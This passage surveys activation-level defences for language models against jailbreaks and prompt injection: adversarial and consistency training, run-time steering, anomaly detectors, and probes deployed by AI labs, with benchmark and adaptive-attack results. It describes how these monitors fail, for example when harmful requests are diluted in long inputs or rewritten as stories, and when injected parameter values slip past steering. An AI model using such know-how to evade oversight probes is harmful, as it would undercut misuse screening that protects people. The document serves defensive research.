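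This brings back a perturbation budget, but one that limits changes to hidden states rather than to text. Some changes within the budget may not correspond to any possible prompt, and a real jailbreak may move the hidden states further than 6.0, so robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to jailbreaks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added latent adversarial training to existing refusal training and adversarial training. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks with minimal side effects, and every training run took less than 12 hours. However, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that the method needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful.

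*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes adversarial training more efficient by training a small intervention on the hidden states instead of updating all the weights. The intervention worked best when it covered a window of tokens at the end of the input and avoided the last layers. The tests used language models as classifiers, so they do not show whether this method protects a model that writes open-ended answers.

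### Matching the activations of a clean prompt

Activation consistency training needs only pairs of prompts, one clean and one attacked. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is the user's task without the injected instruction. For jailbreaks, it is the plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses.

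The training minimises

Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_new(attacked)[ℓ, t] − h_orig(clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²,

where ℓ runs over all layers and t over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. These are typically about six formatting tokens, which end the user's turn and open the model's. By this point the model has read the whole prompt but has not yet begun to reason. If its hidden states there match those for the clean prompt, it should respond as if the attack were absent. The same loss on ordinary prompts limits changes in normal behaviour.

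Shah and colleagues compare this with output-level consistency training, which teaches the model to answer the attacked prompt with the text it wrote for the clean one. That text includes the reasoning, so each training example covers hundreds or thousands of tokens.

On GPT-OSS-20B, output-level training did better than activation-level training on all three fixed tests of prompt injection. The largest difference was on a set of classification tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with output-level training and 29.6% with activation-level training.

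Shah and colleagues then trained a separate small language model to attack each defended model. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts worked. The table gives success rates on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Without a defence, the trained attackers succeeded on 91% to 100% of the examples.

| Model | Output-level, fixed attacks | Activation-level, fixed attacks | Output-level, trained attacker | Activation-level, trained attacker |
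|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 2.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

The fixed tests predicted the adaptive results poorly. With either defence, Gemma-4-E4B resisted almost every prompt injection in the fixed tests, but the trained attackers defeated both defences on nearly every example.

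The 37.0% for GPT-OSS-20B probably understates the risk. Fixed attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time on average, so the best of the four types must have succeeded at least that often. An attacker with eight attempts could have used that type, which suggests that the training did not find the strongest attack.

Activation-level training also made GPT-OSS-20B less useful. Without an attack, its accuracy on the classification tasks fell from 88.8% to 72.1%, compared with a fall to 86.0% with output-level training. Under the trained attack, it resisted all eight attempts on 63.0% of the examples, but completed the user's task at least once without being hijacked on only 39.8%, compared with 68.5% for output-level training. So on at least 23% of the examples, the model with activation-level training resisted every attempt but never did the user's task. On Phi-4-reasoning, output-level training was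 the more harmful of the two, cutting accuracy on the classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Activation-level training worked better against jailbreaks than output-level training. With 40 attempts per request, trained attackers succeeded on at most 1% of requests for three of the five models, 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma-4-E4B. With output-level training, the rates ranged from 1% to 57%. These attackers saw only the models' outputs, and Shah and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to gradients might get past either defence.

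To find what the training had changed, they also averaged the difference between the trained and original hidden states of Qwen3-8B, which gave a single direction at each layer. When they added it to the original model, the model refused nearly all jailbreaks, but at the highest strength it also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. The effect was partial on three of the other models.

### Steering the model at run time

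Activation steering uses such a direction as the defence itself, without retraining the model. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, applies it to prompt injection in agents, which are language models that call tools such as email or web search. At a few chosen layers, the defence changes the hidden state h of every token inside a tool's result to

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

Here d is a direction of length 1 associated with treating text as an instruction, σ is how much hidden states normally vary along d, and α sets the strength. If h = (3, 4), d = (0, 1) and ασ = 4, the subtraction gives (3, 0), and rescaling to the original length gives (5, 0). The defence also disturbs harmless text, because it changes hidden states that have no component along d. For example, (3, 0) becomes (1.8, −2.4).

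Russinovich found d by averaging the difference in hidden states between runs in which the model followed an embedded instruction and matched runs in which it did not. A direction passed the test only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it made the model follow more. For one of the five models, the second half of the test was impossible because attacks already succeeded every time without the defence.

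Many candidates failed, including one direction that distinguished attacks from harmless text very well. Steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%, which suggests that a direction can distinguish attacks without being what causes the model to comply with them.

The next table gives results for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Usefulness is the number of tasks a model completes when it is not under attack, relative to the undefended model.

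| Model | Attacks succeed, undefended | Attacks succeed, steered | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

An adaptive attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 17.5% against the steered version. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. Most of the successes against steered GPT-OSS-20B came from the attacker's starting texts, and rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. Russinovich did not test more than six rounds or run adaptive attacks on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

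How well steering protects an agent depends on the attacker's goal. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, it makes the call the user wanted but with a value supplied by the attacker, such as a different account number. With steering on GPT-OSS-20B, a search over 24 wordings per case found a successful tool hijack in 3 of 18 cases and a successful parameter manipulation in 13 of 18. Without steering, the search for parameter manipulations succeeded in all 18.

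The timing of the model's decision probably explains the difference. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of the injected text could not predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value (AUC 0.527). Once the model was writing the value, the AUC was between 0.824 and 0.903. CounterSteer acts while the model reads, apparently before this decision is visible in the hidden states. Steering during writing did not help either, with attacks succeeding in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 65 without steering.

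The same parameter search succeeded in 1 of 18 cases against SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to prefer the user's instruction, but SecAlign's training had included similar wordings. Russinovich recommends combining steering with a separate check on where each argument came from.

A white-box attacker who knew the exact steering vector succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. This result is encouraging but limited, because gradient attacks are less effective on tokens than on pixels, and this one changed only a suffix. Steering also reduces performance more when the model must reason about the steered text. With test questions placed inside that text, GPT-OSS-20B's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points and its instruction-following score by 15.2.

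CounterSteer is always on, so an attacker has no detector to fool. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, instead use a classifier to set the strength and direction of steering for models that accept images. If the classifier gives a probability p that the input is harmful, the strength is

α = α₀(2p − 1).

At p = 0.9, the steering is 0.8α₀ towards safety. At p = 0.1, it is 0.8α₀ in the opposite direction, which is meant to make answers to harmless questions more informative. On eight fixed types of harmful input, the average attack success rate against LLaVA-v1.5 fell from 62.8% to 5.9%. A missed attack is worse than having no defence, because the steering pushes the model away from safety.

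### Detecting unusual activations

Derya and Sunar rebuilt JBShield, a jailbreak detector that looked for two concepts in the hidden states, each at a single layer. Their replacement, representation trajectory verification, examines the last five tokens of the prompt at three layers. For each of the 15 combinations, it computes

F_ℓ,t = cos( r_ℓ, h_ℓ,t ),

where r_ℓ is the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at layer ℓ. Earlier research links this direction to refusal.

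The 15 cosines form a fingerprint of the prompt. The detector computes its Mahalanobis distance, which allows for normal variation in each direction, from the average harmless prompt (d₊) and the average plain harmful prompt (d₋). The score is

M = min(d₊, d₋).

A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. The detector lets plain harmful requests through, leaving the model to refuse them. The detector needs as few as 20 examples of each group and no examples of jailbreaks, so it does not depend on knowing the attack in advance.

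Derya and Sunar tested the defence on Llama-3-8B with a threshold chosen for 5% false positives. Of nine standard jailbreak methods, it caught every prompt from five, 96% from a sixth, and 88% and 72% from two others. It caught 58% from PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. The original JBShield had caught 77% of PAIR prompts, but it had been given examples of each attack type.

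Adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded on at most 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many steps as a successful attack on the original JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's goals, since the changes that stop the model from refusing also make the fingerprint unusual.

Most image detectors did worse, but 7% may not be the worst case. The detector missed 42% of PAIR's prompts, which were not adapted to evade it, although some of the missed prompts may not have made the model comply. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and did not test attackers who can change the input embeddings directly.

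### Activation classifiers in deployed systems

AI labs use activations mainly to screen conversations for misuse. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations the model has already computed. Running the probe takes much less computation than having a second language model read every conversation.

Anthropic describes such a system for its Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report experiments that informed Google's deployed probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues presented a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The Google and Beam probes are meant to detect when a model is being used to help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because legitimate security work looks similar.

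| System | Harmless use flagged or refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | 0.05% of live traffic refused | about 1% more computation |
| Google DeepMind's probe | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of legitimate security questions | less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier |
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.56% of coding sessions, 5.4% of a harder set of sessions | 0.6% lower output with an extra graphics processor, 4.8% without |

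Only Anthropic's refusal rate comes from live traffic. Its earlier system, which relied on separate language-model classifiers, used 23% more computation. That system refused 3,800 of every million exchanges (0.38%), while the new one refuses 500. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. UNU's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that about 5.5% of exchanges are sent on, and that the final decision gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier.

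*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's system, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This test is more realistic than replaying old attacks, but its criterion is narrow, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would not count as a success. It also tests the whole system, so it does not show how robust the probe would be alone.

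Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe, which scores each token and averages the scores, often misses harmful requests in long inputs. Suppose that ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 and the 990 tokens around them score −0.1. The average is about −0.05, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the request. The probe they selected instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which here would be 5. On real attacks hidden in long inputs, the simple probe missed 99.1% and the selected probe missed 3.0%.

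The selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7%. Using Gemini only for cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using it for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods significantly reduces the success of adaptive attacks.

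Reflection AI's probe updates a running summary of the conversation after each token, so its score can rise at a harmful request and fall if the model refuses. Alfano and colleagues trained it on about a million labelled passages. With both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in their main test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text. On single harmful requests, however, language-model classifiers did better at low false-positive rates.

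Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked against Beam when it had no probe. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, even though the attacker had received no feedback from the probe.
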